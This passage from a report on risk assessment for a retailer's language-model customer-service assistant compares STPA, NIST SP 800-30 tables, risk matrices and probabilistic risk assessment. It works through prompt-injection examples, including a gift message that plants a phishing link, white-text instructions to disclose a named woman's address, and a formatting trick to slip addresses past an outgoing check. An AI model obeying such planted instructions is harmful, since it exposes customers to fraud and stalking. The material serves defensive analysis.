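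In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's main user. A customer might write that the retailer has approved his claim and that the assistant must pay immediately. If the model obeys, he gets a refund he isn't owed, though the $200 limit still holds.

In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text in material that the system will read while serving someone else. Suppose a thief orders a cheap scarf as a gift for a stranger. In the gift message, the thief instructs the retailer's assistant to tell the recipient to confirm her card number at a web address the thief controls. When the recipient emails the retailer to ask who sent the scarf, the assistant looks up the order, reads the gift message and may copy the fraudulent address into its reply. Checking her email wouldn't reveal the attack, because the instruction came from the retailer's own database. The outgoing check for other people's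 postal addresses and telephone numbers wouldn't catch it either.

An analyst who adds these attack classes to SP 800-30 has a much fuller list of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. This limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but it means the three-year guarantee is still missing.

### STPA and the retailer's commands

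STPA analysts find hazards by examining the commands and feedback within a system. The method is based on an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Her central claim, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), is that most accidents in complex systems full of software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

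An STPA analyst treats the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or a language model. Analysts call a command a "control action", a term unrelated to the security controls in SP 800-53. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four steps, which the retailer can take in order.

The first step is to list losses and hazards. The retailer already has its list of losses. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around the system are bad enough. For the loss of wrongly paid money, one hazard is that the assistant has ordered a refund the retailer doesn't owe, which becomes a loss if the customer keeps the money. The analyst can restate each hazard as a constraint, in this case that the assistant must not order refunds the retailer doesn't owe.

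In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who commands what, and what information comes back. The retailer's diagram is small enough to write as a table.

| Controller | Command | What carries it out | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Set the refund limits | Payment software | Monthly totals |
| Model | Issue refund | Payment software | The order record, which shows a refund once the bank has confirmed it |
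| Model | Send reply | Email software | The customer's next email, if there is one |
| Employee | Approve or reject a refund above $200 | Payment software | A summary of the case, written by the model |
| Developer | Replace the model with a new version | The developer's computers | Complaints from companies that use the model |

Drawing the diagram can expose a problem before the analyst asks any questions about it. Here, the employee who approves large refunds sees only the model's summary of the case. If the model gets the case wrong, its summary will probably mislead the one person who is supposed to catch the mistake.

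In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. It might not be given when it should be, be given when it shouldn't be, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. The analyst doesn't yet ask why any of this would happen or whether a safeguard would prevent it. For the command "issue refund", the answers might include:

| Heading | Unsafe command |
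|---|---|
| Not given | The model doesn't refund a customer whom the retailer owes |
| Wrongly given | The model refunds an order that it has already refunded |
| Wrong time or order | The model refunds a returned item before the warehouse has checked that the box isn't empty |
| Wrong duration | The model credits a customer $15 a month while a repair is outstanding, and the credits continue after the repair |

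The first answer shows that none of the retailer's three losses covers an honest customer who never gets her money back, perhaps because the retailer was thinking mainly about its own money. It should add a fourth loss for this case. The duration heading fits less well, because most refunds take only a moment. Mylius enters "N/A" under it for one command, but the monthly credits show that the question is still worth asking.

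### A double refund with nothing broken

The fourth step is to work out what could cause an unsafe command, such as the second answer in the table, a refund on an order that the model has already refunded.

A customer buys a $90 kettle that doesn't work. She writes to the retailer on Monday morning, and the assistant correctly issues a refund. The payment software accepts the command and passes it to the bank, which will confirm it overnight. The order record won't show the refund until then, because the finance staff want their records to match the bank statement. By Monday afternoon the customer still hasn't seen the money, so she writes again. The assistant handles each email without referring to earlier ones, so it looks up the order, finds a complaint about a faulty kettle and no refund, and sends her another $90.

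No one attacked the system, and every part did what its makers intended. The customer was honest, the order record followed its rule, and the model's decision made sense given the information it had. The two refunds totaled $180, so the $200 limit didn't stop them. To enforce that limit, the payment software must have kept a running total that included the first refund, but the model never received that total.

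In STPA, a controller's process model is its picture of the thing it controls. Here the process model was out of date because the feedback arrived a day late. Other causes may have contributed. The retailer's instructions might require the assistant to settle every complaint in one reply, which discourages it from waiting. The customer service manager might have a target for reply times. A dishonest customer who noticed the delay could also write twice on purpose, so the same analysis covers an attack.

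These causes lead directly to requirements. The payment software should mark the order "refund pending" as soon as it accepts a command and reject any refund that would take the total refunded above what the customer paid. A programmer can write both rules in ordinary code, and neither was among the retailer's earlier requirements.

An analyst working from the lists would probably have missed the double refund. It has none of SP 800-30's four threat sources, and none of the 18 events without an attacker resembles it. An experienced accountant might have thought of it anyway, since offices paid bills twice long before they had computers. STPA helps because an analyst without that experience can still reach the question by working through the table.

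The analyst can still use the lists in the fourth step to see what an attacker could do to each input. For example, the analyst can check for prompt injection by asking who can write each piece of text that the model reads. An attacker could put instructions in the retailer's own order record, because customers write the gift message.

### Studies of STPA on AI systems

Researchers proposed using STPA for AI several years ago. Mylius credits Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review of risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries with helping to make the case for it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes STPA as complementary to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. It also observes that scholars had recommended both methods for the social and ethical risks of machine learning,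 but hardly anyone had asked the people who build such systems what they thought. In 2024, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon published case studies of narrow AI systems. According to Mylius, they gave specific examples of how unsafe commands found through STPA could lead to losses.

Mylius then applied STPA to a hypothetical deployment of a frontier AI system, for which other researchers had published a sketch of a safety argument. He listed unsafe commands, chose four to illustrate a range of problems, and worked out one causal scenario for each. The scenarios revealed human, organisational and technical causes that the safety argument hadn't made explicit.

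This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The safety argument was only a sketch that wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so it wasn't hard to find gaps in it. Mylius didn't apply a second method to the same scenario, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have led to similar results. He recommends a pilot study inside an AI company that would track the cost and compare the findings with those of existing methods, which would be a much better test.

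*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues modelled a generic developer from public documents and analysed it with STPA and two related methods. They set aside several older techniques, including FMEA and fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back to the failure of individual parts. They did so because harm can come from interactions between working parts, and because a gradual loss of control may have no single triggering event.

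Analysts use a related method, STECA, to check an early description of a system for missing controllers and missing feedback. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to developers' published safety frameworks, other public documents and laws, and found about 50 gaps or points to question. In four cases, the documents mention a command without naming anyone who gives it. One of these is the command to pause or restrict a deployment, although the documents do name someone who can expand one. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for agents that act so quickly, which is the kind of timing problem STPA analysts look for. They emphasise that their findings concern the public record. A company may well have someone in charge of pausing deployments without saying so publicly.

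*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to software that uses language models to help with safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged requests to the model and reports emailed while the software's own checks still show errors. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. These hazards come from the software around the model, so choosing a better model wouldn't remove them.

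Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues analysed a running AI system, so their work can't show whether companies that use STPA have fewer accidents. Mylius does cite a pilot at Google, though it concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than AI safety. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, and Google reported that their findings would likely have prevented at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done beforehand. Google was judging its own pilot with hindsight, but the effort was modest for a company of its size.

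### Costs and objections

STPA takes effort. Applying the four headings to the retailer's five commands produces 20 questions. Most have more than one answer, and each answer can have several causes. Mylius numbered at least 24 commands in his scenario, which makes at least 96 questions. He says analysts can start with the loss that worries stakeholders most and pursue only the unsafe commands that lead to it. But even a narrow analysis needs a detailed diagram, which limits how much work this saves. The retailer could finish its 20 questions in a few days, but a developer with hundreds of commands would need a permanent team. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks.

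Language models could do some of the analysis. Mylius argues that STPA suits them because it breaks the analysis into small, well-defined tasks whose results people can check. He also cites research concluding that safety arguments written with language models should count as experimental until someone shows they are valid. If a retailer used the same model to run its assistant and to look for the assistant's hazards, the model might also miss the same thing in both roles.

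Another objection is that the results depend on the diagram. Most of the retailer's employees probably assume that a refund appears in the order record at once. If the analyst had drawn the diagram that way, nobody would have found the double refund. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different diagrams from the same sources and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which they say still rely on judgements but allow others to audit them. This is a fair defence if somebody does the audit, for instance by following ten real refunds through the software.

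The same point weakens one of the arguments for STPA. Mylius claims that without a systematic method, analysts cannot be highly confident that they have found every significant risk. That may be true, but a systematic method only guarantees that the analyst has considered everything in the diagram, which may differ from the real system.

A generative model creates a further difficulty, because STPA analysts explain many unsafe commands by what the controller believed. An engineer can inspect a thermostat's temperature reading, and a manager can usually ask a clerk, but a language model has no readable list of its beliefs, and its explanation of a mistake may be wrong. *RL-STPA* (2026) addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. It notes that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but that analysts have to reinterpret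 them when the controller is a trained neural network.

Mylius answers that the inner workings of models are a separate research field, and that hazards can also arise from events in the system around the model. The double refund supports him, because an analyst could find its cause by reading the text that the model received. The three-year guarantee supports him less, because if the model received the correct policy and still wrote "three years", the analyst can record the unsafe reply but can't explain it. The retailer would then need a safeguard that works whatever the cause, such as ordinary code that copies the guarantee terms from the policy into the reply.

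Finally, STPA doesn't rank its results. As *RL-STPA* points out, it is a worst-case method, so an unsafe command goes on the list however rarely it would happen. Mylius notes that the analyst records which hazards and losses each unsafe command can lead to, so the retailer can deal first with those that threaten the worst losses. This doesn't help when two unsafe commands lead to the same loss. Double refunds and empty return boxes both cost the retailer money, and to decide which to fix first, it needs to know roughly how often each happens and how much each costs.

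## Rating risks with the SP 800-30 tables

SP 800-30 has a procedure for ranking a list like the one the retailer's analyst made using STPA. The analyst rates how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, then reads the level of risk from a table. This is quick and needs no statistics. But one of the tables can give harm a higher likelihood than the attack that causes it, and the scales work poorly for a system that answers 10,000 emails a day.

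### Five levels and two tables

NIST uses the same five levels for likelihood, impact and risk. Each level has a range on a scale of 0 to 100 and a single score on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Level | Range | Score | How often an error or accident happens | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 96–100 | 10 | More than 100 times a year | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | 10 to 100 times a year | A severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss or loss of life |
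| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | 1 to 10 times a year | A serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people that doesn't threaten their lives |
| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | A limited effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people |
| Very Low | 0–4 | 0 | Less than once in 10 years | A negligible effect |

For attacks, the analyst rates likelihood by a description instead of a frequency. An attacker may be "highly unlikely" to try (Very Low), "somewhat likely" (Moderate) or "almost certain" (Very High), with Low and High in between.

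The first of the analyst's three ratings is the likelihood that someone starts the attack, or that the error or accident happens. The second is the likelihood that the event then does harm. NIST's Table G-5 combines these two into an overall likelihood, with the first rating in the rows and the second in the columns.

| Starts or happens | Harm: Very High | Harm: High | Harm: Moderate | Harm: Low | Harm: Very Low |
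|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Very Low | Very Low |

The third rating is the impact, which the analyst takes from the scale in NIST's Table H-3 (the last column of the first table above). Table I-2 combines the impact with the overall likelihood to give the level of risk.

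| Overall likelihood | Impact: Very High | Impact: High | Impact: Moderate | Impact: Low | Impact: Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
| High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
| Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Low | Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

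Impact affects the risk rating more than likelihood does. The risk level never exceeds the impact level, so an event with negligible effects is rated Very Low even if it is almost certain. NIST offers all these scales as examples for organisations to adapt.

### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose a man emails the retailer about a late parcel and adds a line of white text on a white background. In that line, he tells the assistant to include in its reply the delivery address from the latest order of a woman he names. This is prompt injection, and the analyst rates the risk of it for the coming year.

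To rate the first likelihood, the analyst considers the attacker's capability, intent and targeting. Writing such an email takes almost no skill, and some people badly want a particular person's address. But nobody seems to have singled out this retailer, and its staff have found no such emails so far. The analyst rates the likelihood Moderate.

The second rating is easier because the retailer can run a test. Suppose testers send 50 of these emails to a version of the assistant with no check on outgoing replies, and 49 get an address back. That is 98%, so the analyst rates the likelihood of harm Very High.

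A leaked address would be a nuisance for most customers, but it could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner. NIST tells analysts to record the maximum impact on the affected assets, so the analyst chooses High. A colleague might reasonably choose Moderate, since few of these leaks would threaten anyone's life.

In the first combination table, Moderate and Very High give an overall likelihood of High. In the second, a High likelihood and a High impact give a High risk. The retailer should therefore deal with this attack before almost anything else on its list.

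### An invented returns policy

Now suppose the assistant tells a customer that he can return a mattress after sleeping on it for 100 nights, but the retailer takes back only unopened ones. There is no attacker, so the analyst uses the frequency column. The retailer has decent evidence because its employees already review 1,000 replies a week. If the assistant invents a returns policy in about one reply in 1,000, it does so about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, and the rating is Very High.

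The top level begins at 100 events a year, which is very few for a system that sends 3.65 million replies a year. If the retailer's engineers cut the invented policies from ten a day to one a day, the rating would stay Very High. To lower it to High, they would need an error rate below about one in 36,500 replies.

The second rating, the likelihood of harm, causes more trouble. Suppose one customer in ten acts on the false promise, which rates as Low. The first combination table merges this with the Very High likelihood of occurrence to give an overall likelihood of Moderate. But a tenth of 3,650 false promises is 365 harmful ones a year, which is Very High on NIST's frequency scale. The table understates the likelihood by two levels because the analyst rates the chance of harm from a single event, and the event happens thousands of times a year.

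If the retailer honours each of these promises at an average cost of $80, a single event is a minor loss, so the impact is Low. The final level of risk is also Low, although honouring them costs $29,200 a year.

The analyst could also count events differently. Perhaps the developer releases a new version of the model twice a year, and each release leaves the assistant repeating one false policy to everyone who asks. If the analyst treats each release as one event, its frequency is Moderate and its likelihood of causing harm is Very High. A few weeks of false promises could well have a Moderate impact, which would make the risk Moderate. The rating depends on what the analyst calls an event, even though the retailer would send much the same false emails in both cases.

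NIST anticipated part of this problem. When harm happens repeatedly, SP 800-30 lets organisations define the whole series as one threat event and rate its cumulative impact. NIST also warns that several Moderate risks can add up to a higher one. The cumulative method should probably be the default for generative models, because their mistakes tend to recur, but in SP 800-30 it is only an option, and an analyst in a hurry could easily miss it.

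### When harm is likelier than the attack

In the hidden-instruction example, the analyst rated the chance that anyone sends the email as Moderate, but the chance that someone sends it and it does harm came out as High. This is impossible if Moderate and High mean the same thing in both ratings, because the email can't do harm unless someone sends it.

The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* makes this criticism using the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic until it fails. It uses the same two ratings and gets the same result. Anyone can check the argument, but the institute has an interest in it. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a rival method that expresses risk in money, and the post ends by recommending it. In a letter to NIST, the institute's director of membership, Luke Bader, names Jack Jones, who wrote the FAIR model, as the institute's chairman.

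The FAIR Institute treats the scores as percentages and multiplies the ends of the ranges. Moderate runs from 21 to 79 and Very High from 96 to 100. The lowest product is 21% of 96%, or about 20%, and the highest is 79% of 100%, or 79%. The midpoint is about 50%, so the overall likelihood should be Moderate. Combined with a High impact, that gives a Moderate risk instead of a High one. If the analyst had rated the impact Moderate, the risk would be Moderate with or without the correction.

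Repeating the calculation for all 25 cells lowers 16 and raises none. In seven of the 16, NIST's overall likelihood is higher than the likelihood of an attack. Repeated attempts can't explain these seven, because a successful attack can't be more likely than an attack. In another seven, the overall likelihood is higher than the likelihood that an attack does harm, which repeated attempts can explain. If 40 people a year try an attack that works 3% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

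The correction doesn't always help. For the invented returns policy, multiplying the ranges reduces the overall likelihood from Moderate to Low, even though the event does harm every day. The calculation treats a score of 96 to 100 as the chance that the event happens once, so it leaves out the 3,650 occurrences. The full FAIR method should avoid this error because it combines how often an event happens with the chance that each occurrence does harm.

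### Scores that are not probabilities

NIST states in a footnote to SP 800-30 that its likelihood is "not likelihood in the strict sense of the term" but a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement. The FAIR Institute expected this defence and asks why NIST then chose a scale of 0 to 100.

The footnote answers part of the criticism. An error that occurs five times a year is almost certain to happen this year, but NIST rates it Moderate, a score between 21 and 79. Those scores can't be percentages, at least for errors and accidents, so multiplying them proves less than it seems to.

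The footnote doesn't explain the order of the levels, though. Scores can rank events without being probabilities, as grades rank essays, but the ranking still has to make sense. "High" may mean something different for overall likelihood than for the likelihood of an attack. If so, NIST should define the levels in its table of overall likelihoods, which currently has no definitions. Attackers may also be drawn to an attack that nearly always works, but NIST already tells analysts to consider whether attackers expect to succeed when rating the likelihood of an attack, so using it again to raise the overall likelihood would count it twice.

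Richard Goyette defended SP 800-30 in a comment on the FAIR Institute's post. According to the institute's *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30*, he argued that strict probabilities would sometimes mislead, and that in those cases an experienced person would do better by weighing the attackers' abilities and the protections in place. He also objected that the institute's correction assumes a dependency between the two likelihoods. The institute replied that experts can weigh the same factors and still give a number, with a wide range if they are unsure, and that any table combining two ratings assumes some relationship between them. The institute's argument is stronger, because Goyette's points support using judgement to set the two ratings but don't justify a combined rating higher than the first.

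The SP 800-30 rating descriptions for attacks have no time frame, but elsewhere in the document NIST requires assessors to specify one, such as six months or a year. The FAIR Institute is therefore less convincing when it complains that the ratings lack a time frame and that "High" could mean this week or within a lifetime. However, an analyst who copies only the tables would miss NIST's instruction.

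NIST doesn't require organisations to use its combination table either. It lists five other rules they could use, depending on their attitude to risk, and asks them to state which they chose. The choice of rule determines the risk rating of the hidden-instruction email, which has a High impact.

| Rule for combining the two likelihoods | Overall likelihood | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's combination table | High | High |
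| Take the higher | Very High | High |
| Take the lower | Moderate | Moderate |
| Use only the likelihood of an attack | Moderate | Moderate |
| Use only the likelihood of harm | Very High | High |
| Average the two scores equally (5 and 10 give 7.5, closest to 8) | High | High |

Taking the lower rating requires no arithmetic and never gives harm a higher likelihood than its cause. It would be a sensible replacement when attacks are rare, but the retailer would still have to treat frequent events as a series.

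### The general case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood and a severity into a level of risk. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that even a matrix with no illogical cells has weaknesses. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give very different risks the same rating, which he calls range compression.

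The retailer would run into range compression when comparing the two events. Suppose it pays 300 double refunds a year at $90 each and 40 refunds for empty boxes at $150 each, for totals of $27,000 and $6,000. Each single event is a minor loss, so the impact is Low and so is the risk, however likely the events are. The retailer can't use the tables to decide which to fix first, but it can decide by multiplying the number of refunds by their cost.

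A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains an example from Cox in which frequency and severity are each rated only Low or High. A hazard that is High on one and Low on the other counts as a medium risk, and one that is Low on both counts as a low risk. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that High starts at 0.5, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 (severity times frequency) and is rated medium, while one with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low.

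Cox warns that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", giving results worse than random choice, when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many real cases, because organisations try hardest to prevent the most serious harms. They tested the warning on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The infections' frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition Cox describes.

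The matrix still ranked the real infections sensibly, with larger risks in the higher categories, although its low category covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3. Reversed rankings appeared only after Vatanpour and colleagues added four artificial infections, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. This is one small data set, and they chose the severity values themselves, but it suggests that the worst failures may be less common than the mathematics implies. They advise against abandoning risk matrices entirely and want organisations to use them to inform decisions rather than drive them.

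Some critics are also developing alternatives. *Fixing NIST 800-30* promotes FAIR, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) comes from a team building its own quantitative tool. The 2021 paper also repeats one of Cox's examples.

### Reasons to keep the tables

The most obvious argument for keeping the rough levels is that they take less time and money than numerical assessments. NIST accepts that numerical assessments are best for comparing costs and benefits, but says the expert time and tools they need can outweigh this advantage. A retailer with 60 possible events might rate them all in two days and save detailed estimates for the five or six that matter most. For a system still being designed, the evidence may support only rough levels.

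The tables also make an assessment easier to repeat. Two analysts who agree on the three ratings will always reach the same level of risk. They may not agree on the ratings, and NIST concedes that experts can produce significantly different results unless the organisation defines each level clearly or illustrates it with examples. The retailer could define a Low financial impact as less than $5,000 and a Moderate one as $5,000 to $100,000. If it applied those limits to yearly totals, double refunds and empty boxes would both be rated Moderate for impact, and the retailer still wouldn't know which was worse.

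NIST asks for a rationale with each likelihood rating, and these reasons may be worth more than the levels. For the hidden-instruction email, the analyst might write "Moderate because our staff have found no such emails, although the attack is easy". If an employee later finds one, everyone can see that the rating is out of date, which they couldn't tell from "Moderate" alone.

The tables can also give a director a rough idea of what a safeguard achieves. Suppose the retailer adds its check on outgoing emails, and the 50 test emails now produce five leaks instead of 49. The likelihood of harm drops from Very High to Low, and the risk of a disclosure drops from High to Low.

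The levels are approximate. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement" and that a borderline choice can significantly affect priorities. A score of 80 is High, while scores of 21 and 79 are both Moderate. NIST also describes the difference between scores of 36 and 70 as relatively significant, but both are Moderate on its five-level scale.

A matrix can also replace likelihood with something easier to establish. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis et al., 2026) proposes this for engineers who use language models in their work. Its matrix combines the impact of a wrong output with the model's autonomy, which has four levels, from assisting a person to acting with no human oversight. In the retailer's case, a refund below $200 would have the highest level of autonomy, and one that an employee must approve would have the second lowest.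 The retailer knows which refunds need approval, but it can only guess how many people will attack it. However, the matrix leaves out the scale of use, so an assistant that answers ten emails a day gets the same rating as one that answers 10,000.

### Harm to society as a whole

NIST's impact scale covers harm to organisations, individuals and the nation, but its examples mostly concern an organisation's work, property and money. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. It keeps the five levels and nearly all of the wording, changes "the Nation" to "the Nation or society as a whole", and lists factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

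One factor is the potential for correlated failures, in which AI systems in several critical services fail together. Thousands of companies might build on the same model, and a fault in a new version could affect all of them on the same day. Another factor is bias that affects a large part of the population. Barrett and colleagues also include models with many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, models that could help improve other AI systems, and badly specified goals, such as a short-term measure used as a proxy for a long-term aim. Few of these factors would apply to the retailer's own assistant, but the model's developer ought to consider all of them.

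Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors not to ignore a scenario just because they can't yet measure its probability or size, and to ask whether their answers would change if they looked beyond the next year. They think NIST's terms "serious" effect and "significant" harm sound too grave for the middle of a scale, and recommend that NIST find wording that places Moderate more evenly between Low and High.

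These additions make it harder for a developer to overlook harm to society, but they don't rank that harm above everything else. A major financial loss at one company and a catastrophe for a whole country are both High on this scale. A Very High rating requires several severe or catastrophic effects, which a single company could also suffer.

Barrett and colleagues allow developers to use numerical estimates of impact instead of levels, which would at least distinguish a thousand deaths from a million, but a better impact scale does not fix the table that combines impact with likelihood. Using only the levels, a developer who put the chance of a society-wide catastrophe at 3% would rate its likelihood Very Low. Even with a Very High impact, the risk would then be Low, the same as for the retailer's invented returns policy.

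## Estimating probabilities without a failure record

The retailer's board can see from a High rating that hidden instructions in emails deserve attention, but not whether to expect two or two hundred disclosed addresses next year. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate such numbers for accidents that have rarely or never happened. They trace the chains of events that could lead to a loss, give each step a probability, and combine the probabilities. Engineers developed the method for machines whose parts fail at roughly known rates. Nobody has comparable failure records for a language model, so the retailer has to rely more on tests, assumptions and opinion.

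### PRA in nuclear power

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) traces the rise of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in aerospace to the Apollo space programme. Its first large-scale use in nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Four years later, a combination of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes this as the kind of accident that the older analysis had struggled to predict and that PRA could model well.

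A nuclear analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. The analyst then draws an event tree that branches on whether each safeguard works, for example whether the emergency pumps start and whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path to get the chance of that outcome.

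To estimate the chance that the pumps don't start, the analyst uses a fault tree to work back from that failure to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. With two pumps, cooling fails if the first pump breaks AND the second pump breaks, OR if the power supply to both is lost. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that would cause the failure. Here, losing the power supply is a minimal cut set with a single fault, so it deserves attention before the pumps.

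The probabilities come from historical records, component tests and expert judgement. A full assessment can cover thousands of scenarios at three levels. The first level gives the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, the second the chance that radioactive material escapes, and the third the harm to people and the environment outside the plant.

Nuclear regulators also require an analysis that uses no probabilities. The operator must show that the plant would survive a fixed list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions. If a pipe breaks and the coolant suddenly escapes, the emergency system must prevent core damage even if the worst single safety system failure happens at the same time. The plant passes or fails, and the operator can't argue that the pipe is unlikely to break.

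### An event tree for hostile emails

Suppose attackers have targeted the retailer more often since its analyst rated the hidden-instruction attack, and now send 10 emails a day instructing the assistant to disclose someone's address. The developer has also improved the model, which follows the instructions in 5% of these emails instead of nearly all of them. Leaving aside the check on outgoing replies, the retailer should expect 0.5 disclosures a day (10 × 0.05), or about 183 a year.

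The retailer now considers buying a filter, a second language model that reads incoming emails and stops 80% of the hostile ones. Its analyst draws an event tree with two branching points, the filter and the first model, and works out how many of the 10 emails take each path. The result depends on whether the two models tend to fail on the same emails.

| Path | Emails a day if filter and model fail independently | Emails a day if the filter misses every email that fools the model |
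|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the email | 8 | 8 |
| The filter misses it, but the model ignores the instruction | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| The filter misses it and the model discloses an address | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Disclosures a year** | **about 37** | **about 183** |

The filter stops 80% of hostile emails in both columns, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure in either case. In the right-hand column, however, the filter prevents no disclosures, because the model would have ignored every email the filter stops.

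The second branching point in the tree needs a conditional probability, the chance that the model obeys an email *given that* the filter has missed it. The analyst would be wrong to use 5% there without checking it. If the failures of the filter and the model are independent, the probability is still 5%. If they fully overlap, it is 25%, because 0.5 of the 2 missed emails succeed. The retailer can measure the probability by sending test attacks through the filter and the model together. Of 1,000 attacks, about 200 would get past the filter, and the model would obey about 10 of those if the failures are independent or 50 if they fully overlap.

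### Why safeguards fail together

Engineers call an event a common cause when it disables several safeguards, such as a flood that reaches both the main pump and its backup in the same basement. If the retailer's filter and assistant come from the same developer, they could share a less obvious common cause. Both models probably learned from much of the same text, and the developer may have trained both to resist the same known attacks, so an instruction in an uncommon language might get past both. A filter from another developer would probably have less training in common with the assistant, though developers draw on much of the same public text.

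The check on outgoing replies has less in common with the model, since it is ordinary code that compares addresses with the database. But an attacker who learns about the check can defeat both with one email, by telling the assistant to write the house number in words and put a full stop between the letters of the street name.

Analysts often leave such links out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so two steps of an attack get easier at once. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five uncertain quantities to 45 for ten, and there is seldom enough data to estimate a correlation for each pair. According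 to Touzet and colleagues, people who apply FAIR, the method whose promoters criticised NIST's tables, also often assume independent factors and no extreme values, which can understate the largest losses.

Analysts can represent the links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events and each event has a table giving its probability for each combination of its direct causes. Arrows could run from "the attack uses an uncommon language" to both "the filter fails" and "the model fails", which would capture one reason they fail together. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 (2^10) rows. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers responding to a new filter and the retailer responding to the attackers.

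### What a clean test can establish

The retailer could try to avoid these difficulties by testing the whole assistant, but finding no failures in 3,000 ordinary emails wouldn't show that the true failure rate is zero. A rare failure could easily be absent from a sample of that size.

If the assistant fails on a proportion *p* of emails, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, which is the highest plausible failure rate, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. The bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

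| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| About 11 million | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 a year |

So after 3,000 clean tests, the retailer can't rule out ten failures a day. To rule out more than one a year, it would need about 11 million clean tests, equal to three years of customer email. Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

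Engineers split a rare accident into steps because its overall rate is too low to test directly. Testers can show with reasonable effort that each of two safeguards fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million attempts. If they always fail together, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. The thousandfold difference depends on the assumption of independence, and testing each safeguard separately provides no evidence for it.

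The retailer's disclosure test, which uses 5,000 emails about other people's orders, is a favourable case for the rule. If none of them led to a disclosure, the upper bound would be 0.06% of such emails. At 10 hostile emails a day, that is at most about two disclosures a year, far fewer than 183.

### Attackers who adapt and customers who change

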